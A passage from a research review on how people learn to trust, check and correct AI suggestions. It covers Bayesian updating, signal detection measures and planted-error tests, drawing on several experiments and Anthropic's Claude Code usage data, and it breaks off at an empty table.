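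| Better skill, new way of supervising | Test people without the partner and record which controls they use | Skill shows in the test, a new method in the controls |
| Fatigue, new way of supervising | Plant serious errors throughout | Tired people miss more of them, while people who check selectively should still catch most |

In the ball game, the improving and worsening partners changed in opposite ways. Planted errors are most useful where missing an error has serious consequences. A later section covers a decline in how often people caught dangerous commands.

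In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) re-analyzed a chess experiment in which 100 people each completed 30 trials. In each trial, they gave an answer, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. After trial 20, the accuracy of the advice fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

In the group whose adviser got worse, 70% of final answers were right in the ten trials before the change, 21% in the next five and 33% in the last five. The group's first answers showed no comparable drop, so the participants hadn't become worse at chess or too tired to think. The procedure also stayed the same, so a new way of supervising can't explain the drop.

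The initial fall in scores mostly shows that people kept following advice that had become bad, since accepting every suggestion would have given a score of about 20%. The partial recovery is better evidence of learning, unless the last five trials happened to be easier. Only 4 of the 48 people in Liu's individual analysis got back to at least 90% of their earlier score. But participants had earned their earlier scores with help from a good adviser, and many probably couldn't have matched them alone.

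### How much should one mistake matter?

To judge whether people learn fast enough about a partner, researchers need a standard of comparison. The usual one is Bayes' rule, which gives the belief a person should hold after combining a starting belief with new evidence. For a partner that is either right or wrong on each trial, the calculation is simple:

new belief = (*S* × starting belief + successes) ÷ (*S* + successes + failures)

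Here *S* is the weight of the starting belief, measured in trials. Suppose a person believes a partner is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had watched ten trials, so *S* is 10. One mistake should lower the belief to 7 ÷ 11, or 64%, and one correct answer should raise it to 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. If the partner is right on three of the first ten trials, the belief should fall to 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. The eleventh trial can then move it by only about 2 points.

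As people gain experience with an AI partner, each new trial changes their judgment of it less. An intervention rate that levels off may therefore mean that the person has already learned what the partner can do.

The formula assumes the partner's reliability never changes. After 20 trials with a partner that is right 80% of the time, the person in the example should estimate that it is right 77% of the time. If the partner's accuracy then drops to 20%, ten more trials lower that estimate only to 62.5%. Someone who suspects the partner has changed should give the old trials less weight and adjust much faster. People in the chess experiment may have been slow to recover because they reasonably assumed the adviser would stay the same.

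### Trust after each success and failure

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how trust changed from trial to trial. Seventy-five people studied a series of pictures, then tried to recognize which of two pictures they had seen. On each of 40 trials, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. After each trial, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant.

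| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. The Bayesian learner in the example also lowers their estimate of the partner more after a mistake (6 points) than they raise it after a success (3 points), because anyone who expects a partner to be right learns more from seeing it fail. If the learner expected the partner to be right 80% of the time, the ratio would be four to one. The asymmetry alone therefore doesn't show that people judge machines too harshly, though the comparison is rough because trust ratings aren't probabilities.

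Other differences are harder to justify. Trust in the aid fell 5.0 points when people gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice, but 3.7 points when they kept their answer, even though the advice was equally wrong in both cases. Yang and colleagues describe this as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. As a result, people who catch a partner's mistakes may lose less trust in it than people who let the same mistakes through.

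Correct advice also raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong. This is less clearly a bias, because an aid that succeeds where the person fails is more useful to them.

### Beliefs that move half as far as they should

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people directly with the Bayesian standard. In the experiment, at Delft University of Technology, 240 people used one simulated assistant for three tasks, with ten trials of each. The assistant was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. On each trial, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

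The researchers estimated *S* by asking people before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. For example, someone who starts at 70% and expects to reach 85% after one correct answer has an *S* of 1, because (0.7 + 1) ÷ 2 is 0.85.

People tended to change their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. The main estimate of *S* was 0.52, based on 3,430 belief updates. Other methods, which covered 5,670 to 6,560 updates, gave 0.47 to 0.49. At that rate, the person who should go from 70% to 64% after a mistake would only go to about 67%.

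People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. If their belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational person would start afresh, because the tasks are unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since an AI system that does well at one task is often good at others too. But the habit can still mislead people, as when someone who has just seen the assistant answer nine of ten picture questions correctly expects too much of it on a grammar task.

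Believing the AI was 10 points more accurate raised people's odds of letting it answer by about 21%, while being 10 points more confident in themselves lowered those odds by about 14%.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) re-analyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the reported beliefs didn't move at all after feedback, so the average of half a step doesn't describe a typical response. Among the beliefs that did move, the estimate rose to 0.95. Because this figure excludes the reports that didn't move, it doesn't show that people learned at nearly the ideal rate.

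Some people's beliefs may have changed too little to show up in their reports. Suppose the person in the example rounds every belief to the nearest ten. After a success, their belief rises from 70% to 73%, and they report 70% again. After a mistake, it falls to 64%, and they report 60%. The report stays the same and then jumps, even though the belief changed both times. Similarly, one person might accept nearly everything for weeks and then suddenly start checking, while the average intervention rate for a large group changes smoothly.

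### Mistakes that leave trust unchanged

People may also miss an AI partner's mistakes. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot system that estimates how trustworthy its answers are and how much the user trusts it. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over a total of 144 recorded steps. A hidden operator sometimes added flaws to the answers and lowered the system's trustworthiness score. The estimate of the user's trust stayed the same after 16 of 25 such changes, even though users could see the trustworthiness score.

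That trust estimate gives about 85% of its weight to whether the person accepted the answer and the rest to their ratings. An unchanged estimate therefore mostly shows that people accepted answers about as often as before. The operator also decided what counted as a flaw and how serious it was, so some flaws may have been too subtle to notice. Ding and colleagues say the results describe what their tool records and don't generalize them to other users.

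When the system estimated that a person trusted it too much, it displayed a warning to verify the output carefully. Used alone, this warning left the trust estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 steps.

### Learning which suggestions to doubt

People can learn a lot about a partner without changing how often they intervene. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of colored dots, then an AI's answer about which color had more dots and its confidence in that answer. People judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time.

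For some people, the confidence was unbiased. For others, it was too high, too low or reversed, so that the AI was more often right when it sounded unsure. The table converts the results into rejection rates for the first and last ten of 50 trials:

| Stated confidence | Correct judgments | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | All answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 62% to 86% | 52% to 82% | 28% to 10% | 40% to 46% |
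| Too high | 55% to 87% | 38% to 81% | 28% to 8% | 33% to 45% |
| Reversed | 42% to 69% | 32% to 65% | 49% to 27% | 41% to 46% |

When the confidence was too low, correct judgments rose from 62% to 88%. With unbiased confidence, people became much better at choosing which answers to reject, but their overall rejection rate rose by only 6 percentage points, so that rate alone does not show most of the learning.

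Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with a model in which people translate the AI's confidence into their own estimate of its accuracy:

log-odds of estimated accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). *b* represents general trust in the AI, and *w* represents how strongly the person responds to its confidence. At the start, *b* was typically 0.60 and *w* was typically 0.69. People therefore expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence, and about 89% of the time when it reported 90%. In the model, each surprise changes both numbers, and both fall when a confident answer proves wrong.

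In the reversed-confidence condition, people had to learn to make *w* negative. Among those who learned the pattern, *w* averaged −2.15 by the end. But 44% of people in this condition failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, and their average *w* was close to zero. They had stopped taking high confidence as a good sign but hadn't begun to take it as a bad one. In each of the other conditions, fewer than 15% failed to learn.

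### When behavior changes but trust doesn't

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) measured trust and behavior separately as an aid's accuracy changed. People judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People rated their trust every ten trials and were never told which answers were correct.

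Average trust didn't change detectably in either group or differ between the groups. The researchers also measured dependence, the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer. It rose by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about 3 with the worsening one. Neither trend was significant alone (p = 0.15 and p = 0.05), but the groups' patterns differed significantly (p < 0.001).

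Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. However, the switch fraction can follow an aid's reliability even if people learn nothing about the aid. Suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time. That person will be wrong in 30% of disagreements with an aid that is right half the time, and in all disagreements with an aid that is always right. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers and so more willing to change them. If they switch in 50% of disagreements when they are wrong and 30% when they are right, the switch fraction is 36% with the first aid and 50% with the second.

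That 14-point rise is similar in size to the changes over the experimental session, which were a rise of about 10 points and a fall of about 15. Separate switch rates for right and wrong advice would show whether people had also learned about the aid. The researchers excluded 59 of the 139 people they recruited, mostly or entirely because their first answers were too inaccurate, so the results describe only people who did the task reasonably well on their own.

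### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Product records cover far more people than these experiments but lack their controls. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that people who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

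Experienced users seem to trust the agent more if we look at how often they let it act without approval, but less if we look at how often they interrupt it. Anthropic attributes this to a difference in how they supervise. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad command before it runs and so rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run freely has to interrupt to stop it.

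The whole rise in interruptions could come from users letting the agent run freely more often instead of approving each action. Suppose that, regardless of experience, people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when the agent runs freely. The overall rate is then 5% if the agent runs freely in 20% of turns, and 9% if it does so in 40%. If the real gap is smaller than this roughly 20-fold difference, something else must also contribute. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and may be better at judging when to step in.

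Anthropic used its own AI model to classify 500,000 interruptions and found that only about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections.

Comparing new users with experienced ones can't show that individuals changed. People who dislike the agent may leave before their 750th session, and those who stay may have been more willing to let it run from the beginning. Suppose keen users let it run freely in 40% of sessions and cautious users in 15%, and neither group changes over time. If a fifth of newcomers are keen, newcomers as a whole let it run freely in 20% of sessions. If only keen users reach 750 sessions, the rate doubles to 40% at that point.

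This kind of selection is likely here. The study included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends. The agent itself may also have improved between their first sessions and their 750th. Among Anthropic's own employees, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell.

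The gap between experts and novices can shrink considerably when researchers compare similar sessions. In a June 2026 analysis, Anthropic found that the agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and 5 for novices, or 140% more for experts. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the AI model, each step up a five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over four steps. The analysis rated how well people understood the task, not how long they had used the agent, but differences between sessions also affect comparisons by length of use.

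Even researchers who followed the same people from their first session would need to account for changes in the product. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default on most plans, so new users now skip most permission prompts without choosing to. A high share of sessions without those prompts is therefore weaker evidence of what users have learned.

### Learning needs feedback

In the experiments with dots and pictures, people could tell after every trial whether the AI had been right. People often can't do this in everyday use. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask AI about things they don't know, which makes its mistakes hard to spot. The result of a job application may arrive weeks after the AI's advice and depend on many other things. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer.

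Most studies also leave out feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analyzed 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Only 10 told participants the correct answers as they went along. The typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice.

Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people working with AI to that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They measured the difference in standard deviations, so 0 means the combination only matched the better one. The average was −0.17 in studies without feedback and 0.12 in studies with it. Their model-based estimate of the advantage of feedback was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so the advantage could be substantial or close to zero.

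The link was stronger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations, the average was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. People may need to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers before explanations can help them. But only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the estimated advantage of feedback was again uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 0.94.

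None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may also have used easier tasks or better-designed systems. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding other study characteristics one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This makes those characteristics a less likely explanation but can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. Feedback teaches people about both the task and the partner, so better results wouldn't show which kind of learning had helped.

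Feedback about a person's own performance may not be enough to help them correct an AI's mistakes. Liu also re-analyzed a logical-reasoning experiment with 249 people, some of whom received a tutorial that helped them judge how well they were doing. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial did not detectably change how often people reached the right answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

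Only 3 of the 10 studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. Berger and colleagues also checked three studies for which they had trial-level data. People learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about its performance.

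## How can active correction be told from passive deference?

People can accept a suggestion with or without checking it, and the overall intervention rate can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which suggestions people changed, what they would have chosen alone, and what they looked at before deciding.

### Two people with the same intervention rate

Suppose an AI partner makes 100 suggestions, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two people each change 20 of them. Person A changes 16 of the wrong ones (80%) and 4 of the right ones (5%). Person B changes 4 of the wrong ones (20%) and 16 of the right ones (20%).

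Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates ability from readiness to act. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells wrong suggestions from right ones. The tendency to intervene, which the theory calls the criterion and writes as *c*, is how readily the person changes suggestions of either kind:

d′ = z(rate on wrong suggestions) − z(rate on right suggestions)

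*c* = −½ × [z(rate on wrong suggestions) + z(rate on right suggestions)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. A person with a d′ of 0 changes right and wrong suggestions equally often. The higher *c* is, the more reluctant the person is to intervene.

Person A's sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and person B's is 0. The table adds person C, who is as sensitive as A but readier to intervene:

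| Person | Wrong suggestions changed | Right suggestions changed | All suggestions changed | d′ | *c* | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.40 | 92% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.84 | 68% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 26% | 2.5 | 0 | 89% |

The last column assumes that every change switches an answer between right and wrong, as happens when only two answers are possible. Person A keeps 76 right suggestions and fixes 16 wrong ones, for 92% accuracy. Person B keeps 64 and fixes 4, for 68%.

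Person C catches more errors than Person A but also overrides more correct suggestions. C's policy could be better if a missed error is dangerous and an unnecessary change only wastes time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, defines over-reliance as having a criterion for accepting suggestions that is too lenient for the stakes.

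How readily a person should follow an AI also depends on which of them is more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory to cases where the two disagree. It finds that people do best by favoring neither side when both are about equally accurate, and do better by following the AI more often when it is more accurate. In the latter case, even someone who is poor at telling good advice from bad can do well.

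### The same rate, from 60% to 100% correct

When there are only two possible answers, final accuracy follows from a simple sum, with each term a share of all suggestions:

final accuracy = partner's accuracy + wrong suggestions changed − right suggestions changed

If a person changes 20 of the 100 suggestions, their final accuracy is 100% if they change exactly the 20 wrong ones and 60% if they change 20 right ones. An intervention rate of 20% is therefore compatible with any accuracy between 60% and 100%. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) derive the corresponding limits for any intervention rate and any partner that is right more than half the time.

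A person who changes more than twice as many suggestions as the partner gets wrong must do worse than the partner alone. If the partner gets 20 of 100 suggestions wrong, someone who changes 41 will fix at most 20 and spoil at least 21 that were right. People who can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones would do better never to intervene, because changing 10 suggestions at random leaves them with 6 fewer right answers on average.

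Final accuracy can't replace the separate rates, either. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation for an AI that is right 70% of the time. With one, people override 70% of its suggestions, and with the other, they override 10%. Both groups end up 60% accurate. The first group rejects all the wrong suggestions but also many right ones, while the second rejects few suggestions, all of which were right.

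Schoeffer and colleagues propose a quality score that places a person's accuracy between the worst and best possible for their intervention rate. Person A scores 0.8 and person B 0.2. But someone who changed half the suggestions at random would score 0.5, despite being no better than B at spotting errors. Sensitivity avoids this problem because it would be 0 for both B and the person choosing at random.

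When there are more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong suggestion and replace it with another wrong answer. If person A corrected only half of the 16 errors they noticed, their final accuracy would be 84%.

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, not whether they checked them. Person B may have read every suggestion carefully without understanding the subject. Someone who checks three quarters of the suggestions perfectly and accepts the rest without checking will change 75% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, and so will someone who reads every suggestion but misses a quarter of the errors.

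### Planting errors

Planted errors can help separate attention from skill. If anybody would notice an error by looking, such as a command to delete the wrong folder, accepting it is good evidence that the person didn't look. Accepting a subtle error is much weaker evidence of that. Someone who misses only the subtle errors probably needs more skill, while someone who also misses the obvious ones is probably not reading.

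The planted errors in the ball game were all the same size, so they couldn't separate attention from skill in this way. The next section describes a study that planted dangerous commands.

Researchers also need to test people with correct suggestions that look doubtful. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* warns that a test that counts only the errors people catch gives full marks to someone who changes everything. It recommends placing true but surprising statements alongside the errors and checking that people leave them unchanged.

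Planting errors makes the partner less reliable. If the partner is wrong 5% of the time and researchers replace one in ten of its suggestions with an error, it will be wrong 14.5% of the time. People who notice may start checking more than they would in ordinary work.

Planting only a few errors avoids this but gives a rough estimate. Someone who catches 6 out of 8 has a rate of 75%, but their long-run rate could plausibly be from 35% to 97%. Someone who catches all 8 has an infinite d′. The usual remedy adds half a catch to the count and one error to the total, which turns 8 out of 8 into 8.5 out of 9, or 94%.

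### Finding out what people would have chosen alone

Asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's suggestion makes them form a judgment, so researchers can't use this method to measure how often people would otherwise have accepted a suggestion without forming one. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking for a first answer on only a few trials, chosen at random.

Another option is to have a separate group do the task without suggestions. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, did this with 290 people who judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some groups saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation, and a control group had no AI.

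The groups didn't differ detectably in accuracy or in sensitivity, meaning how well they distinguished puzzles with the theme from puzzles without it. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme. Their criterion was 0.19 lower than the control group's when they saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower when the AI also explained it. For people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, the difference was 0.09 and not significant.

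Recommendations therefore seem to have changed which mistakes people made rather than how many. Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown this. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it wasn't necessarily harmful. People were very reluctant to report a theme at baseline (criterion 1.16), and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral.

A control group can show that suggestions changed people's decisions on average, but it can't identify who stopped thinking for themselves, because it doesn't show what a particular person would have done on a particular trial without the suggestion.

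When answers lie on a scale, researchers can measure how far suggestions shift people's final answers without asking for their first answers. In the ball game, for example, a program could place the suggestion 16 degrees to one side of the landing point for half the players and 16 degrees to the other side for the rest, so that the two suggestions are 32 degrees apart. If the two groups' average final positions were 8 degrees apart, the suggestions would have shifted them by 8 ÷ 32, or 25% of the distance.

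People who sensibly combine two imperfect estimates, their own and the AI's, will move toward the AI's suggestion, so this movement alone isn't evidence of passive deference. The spread of answers is more informative, because very different responses can produce the same average movement or the same average weight of advice. Many exact matches would suggest that people were accepting the AI's answers whole, though some may have checked them first.

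### Estimating a judgment that nobody recorded

Statistical models can estimate what a person would have answered alone, which lets researchers study people who see the AI's suggestions from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues describe one such model, which Tejeda and colleagues published in 2022, for people classifying everyday images, such as animals and vehicles.

People classify some images without help, which allows the model to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty. From these it calculates θ, the chance that a given person would classify a given image correctly alone. It then assumes that people keep an answer that matches the AI's, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability α. When the AI is right:

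chance that the final answer matches the AI's = θ + (1 − θ) × α

Suppose someone working alone would be right on 60% of a set of images, and their final answers match the AI's on 84% of the images it gets right. If α is the estimated switch fraction, then 0.60 + 0.40 × α = 0.84, so α is 0.6.

Tejeda and colleagues compared these estimates with a separate experiment in which people answered first, and found similar patterns of reliance. Boidot, of the French Naval Academy, argues that the model's description of reliance still needs refinement to explain unexpected results.

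The model also assumes that everyone forms a judgment before deciding whether to switch, but people who defer passively may not. If the person in the example copies the AI on 60% of the images without looking at them and ignores it on the rest, they will match 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 84%, of its right answers. The model can't distinguish this person from one who considers every disagreement and switches 60% of the time.

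Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, instead estimate how a suggestion changes the importance people give to different facts. They had 202 people predict whether patients had diabetes from six facts, including age and blood glucose. Some people had no AI help, and their answers provided a model of unaided judgment:

chance of predicting diabetes = S(w₁ × fact 1 + w₂ × fact 2 + ... + w₆ × fact 6)

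Each *w* is the weight of one fact, and S converts the total into a probability, as in the table-clearing model. A suggestion shifts all the weights toward or away from the AI's answer, and the shift is larger when the AI is more confident. The researchers estimated the size of this shift, or "nudge", separately for each person.

When people saw the AI's answer immediately, the model predicted 80% of their final decisions correctly, compared with 77% for the best standard method the researchers tried. Its estimates of unaided judgment were weaker, correctly predicting only 67% of the answers people gave without AI. If someone weighs the facts differently from the average person, the model may count some of that difference as the AI's influence.

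The AI influenced people who did well on a short test of reflective thinking more than people who answered it intuitively. If strong influence meant passive deference, we would expect the opposite. Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people may have recognized that the AI was good, since it was right 87% of the time. However, participants got no feedback on the AI's performance, so they would have had to work this out from the cases alone.

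Both approaches start from how people in general behave. *Mix and Match*, a later model, instead treats decision-makers as a mixture of distinct types, each with its own way of using the AI. This could help identify a group that accepts nearly every suggestion, which an average would hide.

### Following too often, or following the wrong suggestions

People can get poor results by following an AI partner too often or by following it at the wrong times. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information.

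Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Given the available information, the AI has an 80% chance of being right on each of 60 questions. On each of the other 40, it has a 30% chance, so the person has a 70% chance. Always following the AI would give 60 right answers on average. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the first 60 questions and the person on the other 40, and would average 76 right answers (48 + 28).

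Now suppose the person follows the AI on 80 questions and gets 62 right. The ideal decision-maker, if also forced to follow the AI on 80 questions, would choose the 60 where it is stronger and 20 others, and would get 48 + 6 + 14, or 68. The person's shortfall of 14 right answers then divides into two parts:

reliance loss = 76 − 68 = 8

discrimination loss = 68 − 62 = 6

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, while discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people how accurate the AI is may reduce reliance loss, but to reduce discrimination loss, people need help recognizing the cases where the AI fails.

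Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI of similar ability. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People followed it more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

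In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by using their judgments. This left people few useful chances to intervene, so the experiment was a poor test of whether they can improve on an AI.

The discrimination losses may be overestimated. Each review or test question was nearly unique, so the ideal decision-maker the researchers calculated from the data effectively knew the right answer, which no real person could match. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives the ideal decision-maker less information, and report that their conclusions held.

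### Searching for a hostile ship

Records can show whether a person had the time and evidence to check a suggestion. A programmer who approves a 300-line edit after two seconds can't have read it. A long delay is less informative, because the programmer may have been reading the edit or doing something else.

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, recorded how much evidence people gathered. Participants steered a ship on a screen and watched how six other ships responded. One of the six was hostile, and it either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its movements. Participants had to make at least 5 moves and could make up to 35 before naming the hostile ship and its behaviour. About a quarter of each ship's moves were random, so a few moves could easily mislead.

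The 126 people in the analysis did eight trials alone, sixteen with an automated aid and two more alone. From the sixth move on, the aid highlighted the ship it rated most likely to be hostile. The aid was right 87% of the time, and people agreed with it 87% of the time. They still agreed with it 71% of the time when it was wrong, so the matching rates don't show that their trust was well calibrated.

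These figures imply that people overrode about 11% of the right highlights and 29% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.7. This supports Patton and colleagues' conclusion that people weren't always agreeing blindly. But right highlights were so much more common than wrong ones that about 7 in 10 overrides rejected a right one. Even if every override of a wrong highlight had led to the hostile ship, people would have found it on about 82% of trials, compared with 87% if they had always accepted the highlight.

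Participants could agree with a wrong highlight without deferring to the aid. The aid could make a mistake when the participant happened to move in the same direction as a harmless ship, and the same coincidence could have fooled the participant. The trials without the aid give a rough idea of how often this happened. Participants were right about half the time in those trials, so if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the other five ships, they would have chosen any particular one about 10% of the time.

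The image-classification formula can then estimate how often people switched to the highlighted ship when they would have chosen another:

right highlights: 0.50 + 0.50 × α = 0.89, so α = 0.78

wrong highlights: 0.10 + 0.90 × α = 0.71, so α = 0.68

By this estimate, the aid strongly influenced people whether it was right or wrong. Much of the gap between 89% and 71% arose because people would often have found the right ship themselves, and less of it because they recognized bad advice. The estimate is rough, since α for wrong highlights would fall to 0.59 if misleading coincidences made people choose the highlighted wrong ship on their own 30% of the time.

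People made an average of 15.9 moves on trials with the aid and 20.0 without it. They usually continued well past the sixth move, so they rarely accepted the first highlight they saw. But this doesn't prove they were checking it. They had been told in the instructions that the aid became more accurate with more moves, so some may have been waiting for it to improve.

Half the participants also saw an explanation, such as how many of the last 15 moves the highlighted ship had spent shadowing them. They paused for 2.3 seconds when this text first appeared, up from 1.7 seconds on the previous move. They seem to have read it, but it didn't detectably help them reject wrong highlights. They agreed with 74% of the wrong highlights, compared with 68% for people without explanations. A record of what someone opened or read can therefore rule out complete inattention, but it doesn't show that the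 evidence affected the decision.

Without the aid in the last two trials, people did worse than they had at the start. This fits the idea that they had relied on the aid for work they would otherwise have learned to do, though two trials per person is a small sample.

### Judging an AI's puzzle moves

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether people accept mistakes because they have too little information to notice them. It used recordings of a puzzle in which a person described a patterned piece and GPT-4.1 picked one of 24 pieces and placed it. The person could see the target pattern but not GPT-4.1's pieces or board.

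In the new study, 210 people read these conversations from the person's position. After each AI message, they rated how likely it was that the AI had chosen the right piece. They then said whether they would accept the move, ask the AI to undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The AI had chosen correctly on only about 36% of these moves. Each participant saw one of five versions:

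| Version | What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Described | The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hedged | The description, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Self-hedged | The description, with doubt expressed when the AI's own estimates were uncertain | 60% | 50% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
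| Visible board | The original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% | 0.9 | −0.1 |

In the last two columns, an intervention is anything other than acceptance. The values are calculated from the group averages, so they may differ from the averages of each person's scores.

Participants accepted 79% of the correct moves in both the Generic and Described versions. The versions differed in how often people accepted wrong moves, which was 78% of the time for those who saw only the original message and 57% for those who saw the description.

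People given the generic message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones, but this doesn't show they were inattentive. The AI often just repeated the instruction, so even a careful reader had little information to judge by. The study also asked them to rate each move, so they had to form a judgment of it. Their mistake was assuming the AI was usually right. They gave its moves an average 78% chance of being correct, more than twice the true figure.

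The AI's description added only about five words, but people could compare it with the instruction. If someone had asked for a clockwise spiral and the AI described a counterclockwise one, they had a reason to object. Objecting for that reason is close to active correction, and it shows that some apparent deference can disappear when people have something to check.

The higher sensitivity in the Hedged version is harder to interpret because the researchers added expressions of doubt only to the moves they knew were wrong. A participant could have caught errors by rejecting whatever the AI sounded unsure about, without comparing any pieces. That would raise sensitivity even though the participant was still deferring to the AI, by following its expressed doubts.

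The AI's doubts were less reliable in the Self-hedged version, where it expressed doubt on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. People accepted those 13 correct moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw the same moves described without the doubt. They were about as ready to intervene as people in the Hedged version, with a *c* of 0.1 in both, but much worse at choosing when to. This suggests that many people followed the doubts rather than using them as a reason to check the moves.

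Participants judged recorded moves, so their choices had no effect on the puzzle. They also had to rate every move, which probably made them more careful than people who could simply carry on. Poelitz and colleagues note that players in the original live sessions, who couldn't see the AI's board, made very few attempts to correct the AI.

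## How often do people accept wrong suggestions and change right ones?

In recent studies, people accepted anywhere from less than 2% to 86% of wrong suggestions. People and tasks differ, but much of this range comes from how researchers set up the suggestions and which cases they counted.

The highest figure comes from Anthropic, which inserted a dangerous command into paid testers' coding sessions. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) let people consult a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. The lowest figure comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which gave experienced players AI teammates in quiz tournaments.

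| Study | What people saw | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
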